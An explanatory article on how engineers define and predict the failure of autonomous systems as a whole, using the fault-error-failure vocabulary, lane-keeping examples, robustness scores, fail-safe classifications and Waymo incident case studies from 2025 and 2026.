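# Defining and predicting the failure of an autonomous system as a whole

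## What are a fault, an error and a failure?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, chooses its next action and carries it out without a person directing each step. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and others include drones, delivery robots, satellites and software agents that do office work on a computer. These systems have many parts, often from different suppliers, and manufacturers can test each part against its own specification. But passengers and bystanders depend on the whole system. A car may leave its lane even though every part met its specification, or it may still drive well when one of its sensors gives wrong readings. Defining or predicting the failure of the whole system therefore requires separate terms for the condition of its parts and for what the system does.

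The terms "fault", "error" and "failure" come from research on fault-tolerant computers. Groups from two engineering societies formed a joint committee on terminology in 1980. After more than two decades of revisions, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defined the terms broadly enough to cover a single logic gate or a network of computers with its human operators. Because the definitions are abstract, this section applies them to one example, a driverless car keeping its lane on a motorway.

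### The system and its boundary

A system is anything that interacts with other things, which make up its environment. The system boundary separates the system from its environment. If an analyst draws the boundary around the car, the cameras, computer and steering motor are inside it, while the painted lines, rain, passengers and other traffic are outside. Each part inside is a component, and each component is itself a system with its own parts. The analyst stops subdividing when they can't distinguish any further structure or aren't interested in it.

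Someone has to choose the system's boundary, and the choice matters most where people and machines share the work. Some driverless cars have staff in a control room. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), such a "remote intervention operator" may confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary car proposes, or ask the car to stop safely, but may not drive it. The regulation defines the automated driving system as hardware and software only, which excludes the operator, though a paying passenger would probably count the operator as part of the system. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Defining system scope*, the safety assurance of a system doesn't cover anything outside the system's definition, and responsibility for those things lies elsewhere. So a car company that leaves its control room out of the system also leaves it out of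 the safety case, and the control room's safety is not assured unless someone else takes responsibility for it.

A system's service is what it does, as its users perceive it. The service is correct when it fulfils the system's function, which is what people intend the system to do. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that can hand control back to a driver, defines this function unusually exactly for lane keeping. The car must stay in its lane and must not unintentionally cross a marking. Inspectors measure from the outer edge of the front tyre to the outer edge of the line. The car may cross on purpose to change lanes, avoid a collision, let an ambulance through or get round an obstacle, so the same tyre position can be correct service or a failure, depending on whether the crossing was intentional.

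### From fault to failure

Suppose the engineers who trained the car's lane-detection software gave it few pictures of roadworks, where old white lines often remain visible beside the temporary ones. That gap in the training data is a fault, meaning the adjudged cause of an error. The cause is "adjudged" because an investigator has to decide which one to name, and could as well blame the road crew who left the old lines in place.

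The fault stays dormant for months because the car meets no roadworks. When the car does meet them one morning, the software treats an old line as current and places the centre of the lane 90 centimetres too far to the left. This wrong value is an error, a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. The error spreads as the path planner computes a path from the value and the steering follows that path. The car fails when its tyre passes the outer edge of the marking, because the wrong state has then reached the system's boundary, where people outside can observe it. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, call the step from fault to error activation, the step from error to failure propagation, and the step from one system's failure to a fault in the next causation.

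The hard part is often foreseeing what will activate a fault. Most of the faults that remain in large, complex software become active under a rare combination of internal state and outside request that testers struggle to reproduce. Avizienis and colleagues call these faults "elusive".

Avizienis and colleagues give two reasons why many errors never become failures. The first is the system's structure, which may contain redundancy. If the car also carries a detailed map and a satellite receiver, their estimate can override the camera's. Some redundancy is deliberate and some is accidental, and a system with none is hard to build. However, the loss of redundancy can go unnoticed, because a car whose backup has stopped working drives normally until it needs the backup. The second reason is the system's behaviour, since it may never use the wrong value or may overwrite it in time. A misplaced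 lane centre has no effect while the car is standing still, and the next camera image may replace it before the wheels have moved.

*Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) describes the same pattern in computer hardware, where only a fraction of faults become errors and only some of those errors become failures. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on safety-critical autonomous systems, assigns a probability between 0 and 1 to a missed detection passing from each function to the next. It generalises an older model that in effect sets every such probability to 1, so that a missed detection always passes on.

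### The closed loop

Lane keeping is also a closed loop, in which the system's outputs change the situation it must handle next, and this determines what happens to an error. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the European Commission's amendment to the driverless-vehicle rules, includes small, real-time changes in steering that maintain lane position in its definition of an "operational function". Each of these changes moves the car, which slightly changes its view of the road.

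A toy calculation gives the flavour. Let *x* be the car's distance to the left of the true lane centre and *e* the distance by which the software misplaces that centre. At every correction the steering closes a fixed share *k* of the gap between where the car is and where the software places the centre:

*x*(next) = *x* + *k*(*e* − *x*)

If *k* = 0.2 and the car starts in the middle of the lane, the error of 90 centimetres moves it 18 centimetres to the left after one correction. If the error then disappears, the loop brings the car back to 14 centimetres from the centre, then 12, then 9 and so on, and nobody in the car would notice. If the error persists, the car moves to 18 centimetres, then 32, then 44, and approaches a resting position 90 centimetres from the true centre. The tyre starts 80 centimetres from the far edge of the marking, so it crosses that edge on the tenth correction.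 A persistent error of 70 centimetres would never take it across. Real steering also involves speed, heading and the curve of the road, but it is still true that whether the car fails depends on how long the error lasts and how much room there is to spare, as well as on the size of the error.

Playing recorded video through the lane software opens the loop. The software's output no longer affects the next image, so neither the recovery nor the slow drift can appear.

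### Failure at which boundary?

The lane-detection software is a component, and a component is a system. When it delivers the wrong lane centre to the path planner, it has failed, by the definition above, at its own boundary. The car has not, or not yet. For the car, the component's failure is a fault. The scheme repeats at every level, so that the name of an event changes with the boundary:

| Boundary drawn around | The software misplaces the lane centre | The tyre crosses the line |
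|---|---|---|
| The lane-detection software | Failure | Event in the environment |
| The car | Fault, which puts an error into the path planner | Failure |
| The ride service, with its cars and control room | Error inside one component | Fault, which may lead to a cancelled trip |

"The system failed" therefore means little unless the speaker specifies which system. Official texts do not always distinguish a component's failure from the system's. The United Nations regulation counts the loss of a single sensor as a failure of the automated lane keeping system, even though the car may still keep its lane. In the 2004 vocabulary, the sensor has failed and the lane keeping system has a fault. At component level, the difference between an error and a failure can also be a matter of degree. A perception system is always slightly wrong about distances, and *Safety integrity framework for automated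 driving* (2025) treats an error as a failure of the component once the error is large enough that this is the cautious choice.

Some standards put error before fault. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that the terms vary in meaning between fields, and adopts definitions from the software-engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, under which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. A programmer's slip is an error under these definitions, though Avizienis and colleagues would class it as a human-made fault. Their 2004 order is still used for new kinds of system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to software agents built on language models, where a malformed command to a tool is an error from which the agent can recover.

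Even with the boundary fixed, people can disagree about whether a system has failed. Avizienis and colleagues define failure as a departure from the system's function, meaning what people wanted it to do, and a written specification can misstate that function. They therefore warn that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

### Operating domain and hazard

A claim that a car keeps its lane applies only within the car's operating domain, which is the set of places, weather, tasks and users its makers designed it for. Regulators call this the operational design domain. For the United Nations lane-keeping rules, it consists of roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, at speeds up to 130 kilometres per hour. A UN forum approved broader rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global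 rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the draft required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, types and condition of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. If the domain excludes snow and snow covers the lane markings, the claim no longer applies, but the car still has to respond sensibly, usually by stopping in a safe place.

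A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions in the environment. The car that has drifted over the line at motorway speed is in such a state. The same state can be harmless when the next lane is empty, but people may die if there is a lorry in it.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation uses "functional safety" for hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour and "operational safety" for hazards that arise "without system faults", for example from a missed detection, fog or foreseeable misuse. Here "fault" has a narrow meaning, an abnormal condition in hardware or software. Under the wider 2004 definition, a detector that cannot cope with fog inside its operating domain does have a fault, which its developers introduced. Whether an accident can happen without a fault therefore depends partly on how the word is defined.

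### Reliability and safety

Avizienis and colleagues define reliability as "continuity of correct service" and safety as "absence of catastrophic consequences on the user(s) and the environment". It is easy to build a car that has only one of these properties, though people confuse the two in everyday speech.

Reliability and safety are different properties. Suppose a lane keeper is specified only never to cross a marking, and it has not touched one in ten years. When a lorry swerves into its path and the next lane is free, it stays in its lane and hits the lorry. It is perfectly reliable as a lane keeper, but it is unsafe. A car that parks in a refuge area whenever its camera and map disagree by a few centimetres hurts nobody, but it is unreliable because it seldom completes a trip. Software agents face the same trade-off. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that stopping can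 preserve safety while leaving the task undone.

Nancy Leveson devotes an early section of *Engineering a Safer World* to the confusion between reliability and safety. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes her conclusion that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". It accepts that either can occur without the other but still holds that they are correlated. Both views can be right, depending largely on whether the system can safely stop operating. A car usually can, but an aircraft in mid-flight can't, so for the aircraft a loss of service is very nearly a loss of safety.

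### Two ways of studying a system

Treating a system as a black box means studying it only through its inputs and outputs. A tester might take the car to a track, vary the bends, the rain and the state of the markings, and record the distance from tyre to line. Decomposition means analysing a system through its components and the connections between them. An analyst would list the camera, detection software, planner and steering, ask how each can fail, and trace how each failure would affect the next component.

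Both terms describe the tester's method, and either method can be used on any car. A tester who has the full design but ignores it is doing black-box testing. Approval under the United Nations regulation involves some of each method. The manufacturer provides documents that give access to the basic design, and the vehicle must also pass tests on a track and on public roads.

A black-box tester can record a system's failures because they happen at its boundary. Errors and internal faults lie inside that boundary, so an analyst has to decompose the system to observe them. Decomposition always stops at components that the analyst cannot or does not want to divide further. In a driverless car, one of these may well be the neural network that finds the lane.

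## When has an autonomous system failed?

Before a black-box tester can record a failure, someone has to choose what counts as one, and several criteria are in use. Testers can compare the system's behaviour with its written specification or with what people wanted it to do. A safety engineer may ask whether the system stayed within safe operation, while in crash databases the criterion is mostly whether it caused harm. A car that runs a red light and hits a cyclist has failed by all four criteria, but cases in which the criteria disagree are harder to judge.

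### Harm and risk

Harm is the easiest criterion to apply because injuries and damage leave records, but whether harm occurs depends heavily on luck. A car that drifts out of its lane at motorway speed fails by this criterion only if it hits something. The criterion also counts harm the system didn't cause, as when someone drives into a driverless car waiting at a red light. A manufacturer that relies on harm to identify failures learns of them too late to prevent the harm.

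Judging a system by whether it operated safely removes the element of luck, because the judgment depends on the risk the system ran. In the car industry, safety usually means the "absence of unreasonable risk", as the engineer Philip Koopman and the lawyer William Widen note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Someone then has to decide how much risk is reasonable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) contrasts this with an absolute definition, under which a safe system poses no risk. No car on open roads could meet the absolute definition, because its makers can reduce the risk but never eliminate it. Rules that demand absolute safety would leave developers unsure of their legal position and might keep autonomous cars off the road.

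### Function, specification and material

Engineers disagreed about what "failure" means long before driverless cars existed. Del Frate (2014) surveyed the engineering literature in *Failure*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, and separated three notions of failure that engineers often mix, sometimes within one paper.

The traditional notion of failure is function-based. The International Electrotechnical Commission defines it as an item's loss of the ability to perform a required function. An item that still operates has failed if its performance falls outside the tolerance. For example, a shutdown valve in a chemical plant might have to close in 10 seconds, give or take 4. It fails if it takes 15 seconds, or if it takes 5, because closing too fast can send a pressure shock through the pipes.

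Specification-based failure is narrower. An item fails in this sense when it stops performing as specified even though it has been used under the conditions it was designed for. Del Frate mentions a mountaineer who complained that his iPod stopped working on the way up Everest. Apple specified a maximum altitude of 3,000 metres, so the iPod lost its function without a specification-based failure.

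Material-based failure is a permanent change in an item's material or shape that leaves it unable to perform as specified, or much more likely to lose that ability.

Del Frate's test case is a real one, a stainless steel tank on a trailer, which bacteria had badly corroded from the inside but which did not leak. The engineer who investigated it wrote that the tank had failed. Others, discussing the same tank, wrote that it was functioning properly. Del Frate varies the story to produce every possible combination of verdicts:

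| What happens to the tank | Function-based failure | Specification-based failure | Material-based failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated washing water corrodes it, but it does not leak | No | No | Yes |
| The same corrosion makes a hole | Yes | No | Yes |
| Defective steel corrodes, but the tank does not leak | No | Yes | Yes |
| The defective steel corrodes right through | Yes | Yes | Yes |
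| A bad weld leaves a crack that leaks | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same crack lies near the top, and the user never fills the tank that far | No | Yes | No |
| The user overfills the tank, and liquid expands and leaks out | Yes | No | No |
| The tank is sound | No | No | No |

Because all eight combinations can occur, none of the three notions implies another or rules it out.

The distinctions drawn for the tank apply fairly well to cars. A car that loses its lane in snow, outside its operating domain, has lost its function without breaching its specification. A car that is specified to keep its lane up to 130 kilometres per hour but cannot do so above 120 is in breach. An owner who never drives that fast will not notice, just as the tank's user never noticed the crack near the top.

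The material notion is less useful here because software does not corrode, and a neural network with a gap in its training can steer a car off the road while all the car's hardware is in perfect condition. A scratched camera lens does count as a material-based failure, but as long as the car drives normally, the scratch is only a fault in the 2004 vocabulary. It is a good reason to take the car to a workshop, but it does not show that the car as a whole has failed.

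### When the specification is wrong

The specification is an attractive criterion because people can write it in advance and test against it, but designers forget things. Avizienis and colleagues allow for this in their definition of failure. A service fails either because it does not comply with the functional specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. They call such a defect in the specification a specification fault. It may be an omission or something that should not be there, such as an unwarranted assumption or a typing error.

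The lane-keeping system that hit a lorry rather than cross a lane marking complied fully with its specification. It still failed under the clause, because nobody who wanted a car to stay in its lane wanted it to hit a lorry to do so.

As Avizienis and colleagues acknowledge, people may recognise a failure due to an omission in the specification only after it has happened, from its consequences. Testing will not reveal it earlier if the pass criteria come from the same specification, because the tests will have the same gap. A manufacturer might also object that, with enough hindsight, anyone can attribute any bad outcome to an "omission".

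Engineers also disagree about whose wishes define a system's function. Del Frate quotes one who says that customer expectations largely determine whether a product has failed, and another who replies that customers can be perfectly content with a product that performs well below its specification. The question is even harder for driverless cars, because many of the people at risk are pedestrians, who did not buy the car and whose expectations are not in any sales contract. Testing against the specification still makes sense, as long as developers treat each unexpected injury or near miss as evidence about both the specification and the car.

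### Runs, rules and margins

Avizienis and colleagues describe a delivered service as a sequence of states that users can perceive from outside. This gives failure a mathematical form. Write one run of the system as a trajectory

*x* = (*x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

in which each entry holds what an observer could measure at one moment. For a car that would be positions and speeds, and for a software agent the files and messages that it has changed. A criterion of failure is then a set *F* of trajectories, and the system fails on a run if the run belongs to *F*. The harm criterion puts into *F* every run in which the car injures someone. A written specification puts in every run that breaks one of its rules, and this is usually a different set.

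The definition uses whole trajectories because a single state is often not enough to tell whether the system has failed. A car standing at a junction may be giving way correctly, or it may have been stuck there for ten minutes.

Membership of *F* is a matter of yes or no, but many rules concern quantities, and for these an engineer can also compute by how much a run kept or broke the rule. The result is a robustness score. Take the rule "always keep at least 2 m" from other road users, and let *d*ᵢ be the gap at moment *i*. The margin at that moment is *d*ᵢ − 2, and the score of the run is its smallest margin:

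*ρ*(*x*) = min (*d*ᵢ − 2), taken over all moments *i*

Suppose a car drives past a cyclist on two occasions, a sensor measures the gap once a second, and the score is the smallest gap minus the required 2 metres. On Monday the gaps are 4.1, 3.2, 2.6, 2.9 and 3.6 metres, so the score is +0.6 and the run passes. On Tuesday they are 4.0, 2.7, 1.5, 2.2 and 3.1 metres, so the score is −0.5 and the run fails, even though the car didn't hit the cyclist. A collision would have scored −2, because the gap would have been zero.

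More complicated rules follow the same pattern. The score for "always" is the smallest margin over the run, and the score for "at some moment" is the largest. If a run must satisfy two rules, its score is the lower of the two scores; if satisfying either is enough, it is the higher. A looser version of the example rule would let the gap fall below 2 metres, but not at two readings in a row. Each pair of neighbouring readings then scores the larger of its two margins, which for Tuesday gives 2.0, 0.7, 0.2 and 1.1. The smallest is +0.2, so Tuesday's run passes this rule although it failed the original.

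The score measures distance from the limit in the rule, not danger. A car following a lorry at motorway speed with a gap of 2.6 metres scores higher than one passing a parked car at walking pace with 1.5 metres to spare, although the first is reckless and the second is harmless. To combine a rule about metres with one about seconds, someone must also decide how many seconds are equivalent to a metre. A 2-metre rule is only a proxy for acceptable risk, as are the counts of disengagements (takeovers by a human) that some companies report for their test cars. The rule is useful to the extent that runs that break it are more dangerous than runs that do not.

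### Is stopping a failure?

A driverless car in trouble can usually stop, but whether stopping counts as a failure depends on terms that engineers have used loosely. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) found that papers on automated driving often use "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" without defining them, and that the published definitions conflict. The paper instead classifies a system by whether it has a fault, whether it can hold a safe state (one without unreasonable risk), whether it still provides its specified functionality and, if so, how well.

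Suppose a car loses a camera. If it keeps driving at least as well as a fault-free car should, it is fail-operational for that fault. If it keeps driving safely but less well, say at a lower speed, it is fail-degraded. If it abandons the trip and brings itself to a defined safe state, it is fail-safe. If it cannot hold a safe state, it is fail-unsafe.

These labels apply to a particular combination of faults. A car that copes with losing a camera may not cope with losing a camera and a brake sensor together, and one overlooked combination is enough to make the label wrong for the car as a whole. Just 20 possible faults give more than a million combinations, so hardly anyone could fully check the claim that a car is fail-operational.

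The label also depends on where one draws the system boundary. Stolte and colleagues describe a steering system with two motors, one of which develops a fault and switches itself off. That motor is fail-safe. If the other motor can supply all the force needed for steering, the steering system is fail-operational. If it can supply only part of that force, but enough to drive safely, the system is fail-degraded. Their second example is a car with a separate emergency-stop system. The main driving software may be fail-unsafe for some fault while the car remains fail-safe, because the emergency system stops it.

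A safe stop is a failure by the criterion of intended function, since the passenger wanted to arrive, but a success by the criterion of safe operation. FAME's *Failure* (2025), from an EU-funded glossary, uses the first criterion, and its explanation covers any fault that prevents a vehicle from completing its planned journey. Avizienis and colleagues count a halt as one kind of service failure, but they call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm is about as great as the benefit of correct service. On this reading, a car that stops safely has still failed, but the failure can be minor enough for the car to count as fail-safe.

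How much harm a driverless car causes by stopping depends on where it stops. Standards for automated driving use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it cannot finish a trip, but Stolte and colleagues warn that this condition is not necessarily safe. During a mass power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets and the company had to suspend its service for a time, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A stopped car may pose little risk to its passenger but considerable risk to someone waiting for an ambulance that is stuck behind it. Stolte and colleagues' scheme also doesn't cover the power cut, because it starts from faults within the system and assumes that the system's specification is adequate.

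Moving out of traffic is sensible after most collisions, but it can be worse than stopping in place. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts that the robotaxi then moved 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian pinned underneath.

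### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8.30am on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, released its preliminary findings in March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was travelling empty at 17 miles per hour. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queued in the oncoming lane and crossed quickly between it and the large Chevrolet Suburban in front. The car braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped almost at once and stayed there until a remote assistant in Michigan, who had contacted the emergency services, directed it to move to the side.

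In March the board had not yet determined the probable cause. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened its own investigation five days after the collision. Its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and describes the girl running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The board, after studying video, instead described a queue at a stop sign.

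The system failed by the harm criterion, but only narrowly. It was briefly unclear whether anyone had been harmed, because the local police did not report any injuries, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). The speed limit is the written rule that an outsider can check most easily. It was 25 miles per hour at the point of the collision, and the car was well within it. But a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, which a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 miles per hour. The preliminary findings do not give the car's speed inside that zone, and NHTSA planned to examine whether the system keeps to posted limits around schools.

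Waymo judged the event by comparing its car with a human driver. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14. Because energy rises with the square of speed, an impact at 14 miles per hour carries more than five times the energy of one at 6. The figures are Waymo's own, and the board's preliminary findings give no impact speed.

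Koopman objects that the comparison starts too late. Waymo's model puts a human in the car's place when the child appears, at the speed the car had chosen. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful and competent driver would have already slowed down at the sight of a school drop-off. He told Axios that such a driver might even have taken another route, and pointed out that older drivers have slower reflexes than young ones but much better safety records. The regulator similarly asks whether the car exercised "appropriate caution".

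Waymo's speed figures allow a rough check on how much this matters. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow from speed *v* to speed *u* is proportional to *v*² − *u*². Slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 miles per hour takes 15² = 225. If the car had approached at 15, the speed limit 40 feet earlier, and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped short of the girl. This estimate is crude because a slower car would have reached her path at a different moment, but it suggests that driving two miles per hour slower might have prevented the collision. A human driver, who starts braking later, would have had to approach more slowly still.

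William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo to KQED. He said that its cars follow the speed limit, unlike many human drivers in school zones, and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder. So the car compares well with the drivers who actually use that street, though less well with the kind of driver parents would want there.

Waymo has since built a benchmark that could address Koopman's point, a "reference driver" model developed with Delft University of Technology and announced in June 2026 (Waymo, 2026). The older model covers when a human might react to a threat, while the new one can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Running the new model on the Santa Monica approach, with the queue and the other children included, would test the careful-driver standard much better than the 14 mph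 figure does.

### Safe on average

Failure can also be judged by how often the whole fleet crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same four cities between 2021 and 2024. Counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The driverless figures come from just 64 crashes, and the researchers had to judge from the reports which incidents were serious enough to count. The results also varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where there was little data. Still, the overall gap is wide, and one more minor injury would hardly change it, so the Santa Monica collision is not evidence that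 the system has failed by the standard of average risk.

There is a serious case for making average risk the only standard. Nearly 40,000 people a year die in crashes on American roads. If driverless cars drove every mile and were 10 per cent safer than human drivers, about 4,000 fewer people would die each year. Judging crash by crash misses this benefit, because nobody can examine the collisions that a car avoided. A German ethics commission argued in 2017 that regulators should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, and that some unavoidable remaining risk is then acceptable. A report by Kalra and Groves the same year popularised the idea that a 10 per cent improvement is enough to begin deployment.

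*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes both arguments and rejects a single average as the test, partly because of problems with measurement. Human drivers don't provide a single baseline. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile differs about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road. Vehicles differ too. A robotaxi fleet might have 10 per cent fewer deaths than ordinary traffic only because its cars have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver might be worse than a person in the same car, but the braking system would mask the difference. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

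Their other objection would hold even if the measurements were perfect, because an average does not show who bears the risk or why. They imagine a fleet that halves all road deaths, but in which every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. They concede that patterns this neat may be unlikely, but the examples still support the objection, because few people would accept either fleet and their reason cannot be the average.

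The examples show that a good average is not sufficient, though it may still be necessary. Koopman and Widen keep "no worse than a human driver" as a condition of acceptable safety, alongside others such as avoiding negligent driving and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. A fleet has to meet all the conditions, so a low crash rate does not excuse driving carelessly past a school. Avizienis and colleagues similarly use more than one criterion for computing systems. A service failure is a single event, but a system suffers a dependability failure when its service failures become more frequent *or* more severe than is acceptable. The insurance institute's figures mainly concern frequency. They do not show whether one particular kind of failure keeps recurring, which the regulator set out to determine on 9 November 2026, when it opened a query into Waymo cars that pass stopped school buses,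 as reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

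## Can a system fail when every part works?

The school-bus violations that NHTSA is investigating began when two features of Waymo's software, each with a sensible purpose, interacted badly. Waymo had long programmed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes compute that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and did not mention any broken sensor or crashed program.

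### System accidents

A system accident is one that arises from the way parts interact. The term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that some technologies are so complex that their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and so tightly coupled that one event follows another before people can step in. In such systems, he argued, several small failures will eventually combine unexpectedly.

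Perrow's system accidents still start with failures, often trivial ones such as a stuck valve. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, does not require a failure. Leveson (2004) uses Perrow's term in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* and contrasts system accidents with component failure accidents. Leveson and Thomas (2018) go further in the *STPA Handbook*, saying that accidents can happen even when every component has met its requirements.

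One example comes from the coast of Washington state, where people depend on car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. On a ferry, the cars moved with their engines off, so the device disabled them. When the ferries docked, nobody could drive the rental cars ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

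Another example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Sensors on its legs were supposed to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines, but unfolding the legs also made the sensors give brief false signals. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. As a result, the software most probably shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground, though this is not certain because the lander sent no data during its descent.

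### Safety as a problem of control

According to Leveson and Thomas, analysing a system part by part works only if the parts operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together. There must also be no feedback loops, and an analyst must be able to study the interactions two at a time and add up the results. These assumptions are harmless when calculating the weight of an aircraft but false for a closed loop such as lane keeping.

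Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a program, a person or an organisation, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback about the result. It chooses these actions using decision rules and a process model, which is its representation of the state of the process. Accidents happen when the controllers fail to keep the system within its safety constraints. This can happen because a component breaks, but also because a controller acts on a wrong process model, as the lander's software did when it registered a landing that had not happened.

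In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson makes the same case against the standard tools of safety engineering, most of which are 50 to 70 years old. In Leveson's view, the assumptions behind them about what causes accidents are no longer complete.

### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

The car industry has written the distinction into two standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from electrical or electronic equipment that malfunctions, meaning that it departs from its design intent. For example, the radar might go dead, or a software bug might produce the wrong braking command. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that remain when the equipment works as built but the design isn't good enough. The specification may be incomplete, or the technology may not perform well enough, as when a camera cannot pick out flashing lights against a low sun. Such an insufficiency, like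 a dormant fault, does no harm until a triggering condition occurs. The European Commission distinguishes between functional and operational safety in a similar way.

A dead camera clearly belongs under ISO 26262. The defect in Waymo's August release fits better under ISO 21448, since the software followed its rules and the rules were wrong for a bus that was picking up children. But if, under Waymo's design documents, a car must never leave a school bus while the bus's lights are on, the same behaviour departed from design intent and was a malfunction. The recall report doesn't quote the specification, so an outsider can't tell which standard applies.

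Both standards are mainly about the vehicle. Some failures arise between vehicles, or between the vehicles and the people who support them.

### The San Francisco blackout

A power cut on 20 December 2025 led Waymo to suspend its San Francisco service. It affected nearly a third of the city and at one point left 130,000 customers without electricity, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across major routes. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

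As a further precaution, a Waymo car at a dark signal may ask a remote assistant to confirm that its choice is safe before it moves. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment and found that they worked well in smaller outages. On that Saturday, however, so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Videos showed cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo acknowledged that slow responses had sometimes added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. It told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

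Simple arithmetic shows how suddenly such a system can stop coping. If requests arrive at a rate *λ* and the staff can answer them at a rate *μ*, then whenever *λ* is larger than *μ* the backlog after *t* minutes is

*B* = (*λ* − *μ*)*t*

and a new request waits *B*/*μ* minutes. Waymo has not published its rates, so the following numbers are invented. Let the staff answer 80 requests a minute. At 40 requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. At 100 a minute the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. Each assistant is still working at full speed, and each car still asks only when its rules call for it.

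A test of one car at one junction with its traffic lights out would probably have gone well, since an assistant would have been free to answer its request. The trouble came when the same problem led many cars to request help at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the company's methods treat each car as independent.

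If the system is defined as one car, stopping to wait for an answer is merely cautious, but the same stops add up to a failure if the system includes the fleet and the control room. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out.

### A stopped bus in Austin

In Austin, the remote assistant's answer arrived, but it was wrong. By then Waymo had already corrected the defect that was in its August release. In the first known case, on 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on too early. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed a correction on all its affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect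 and knew of no collisions.

The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by 20 November, when it asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when pupils get on and off buses. The company refused and had received its 20th citation by 1 December, a district spokesman told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

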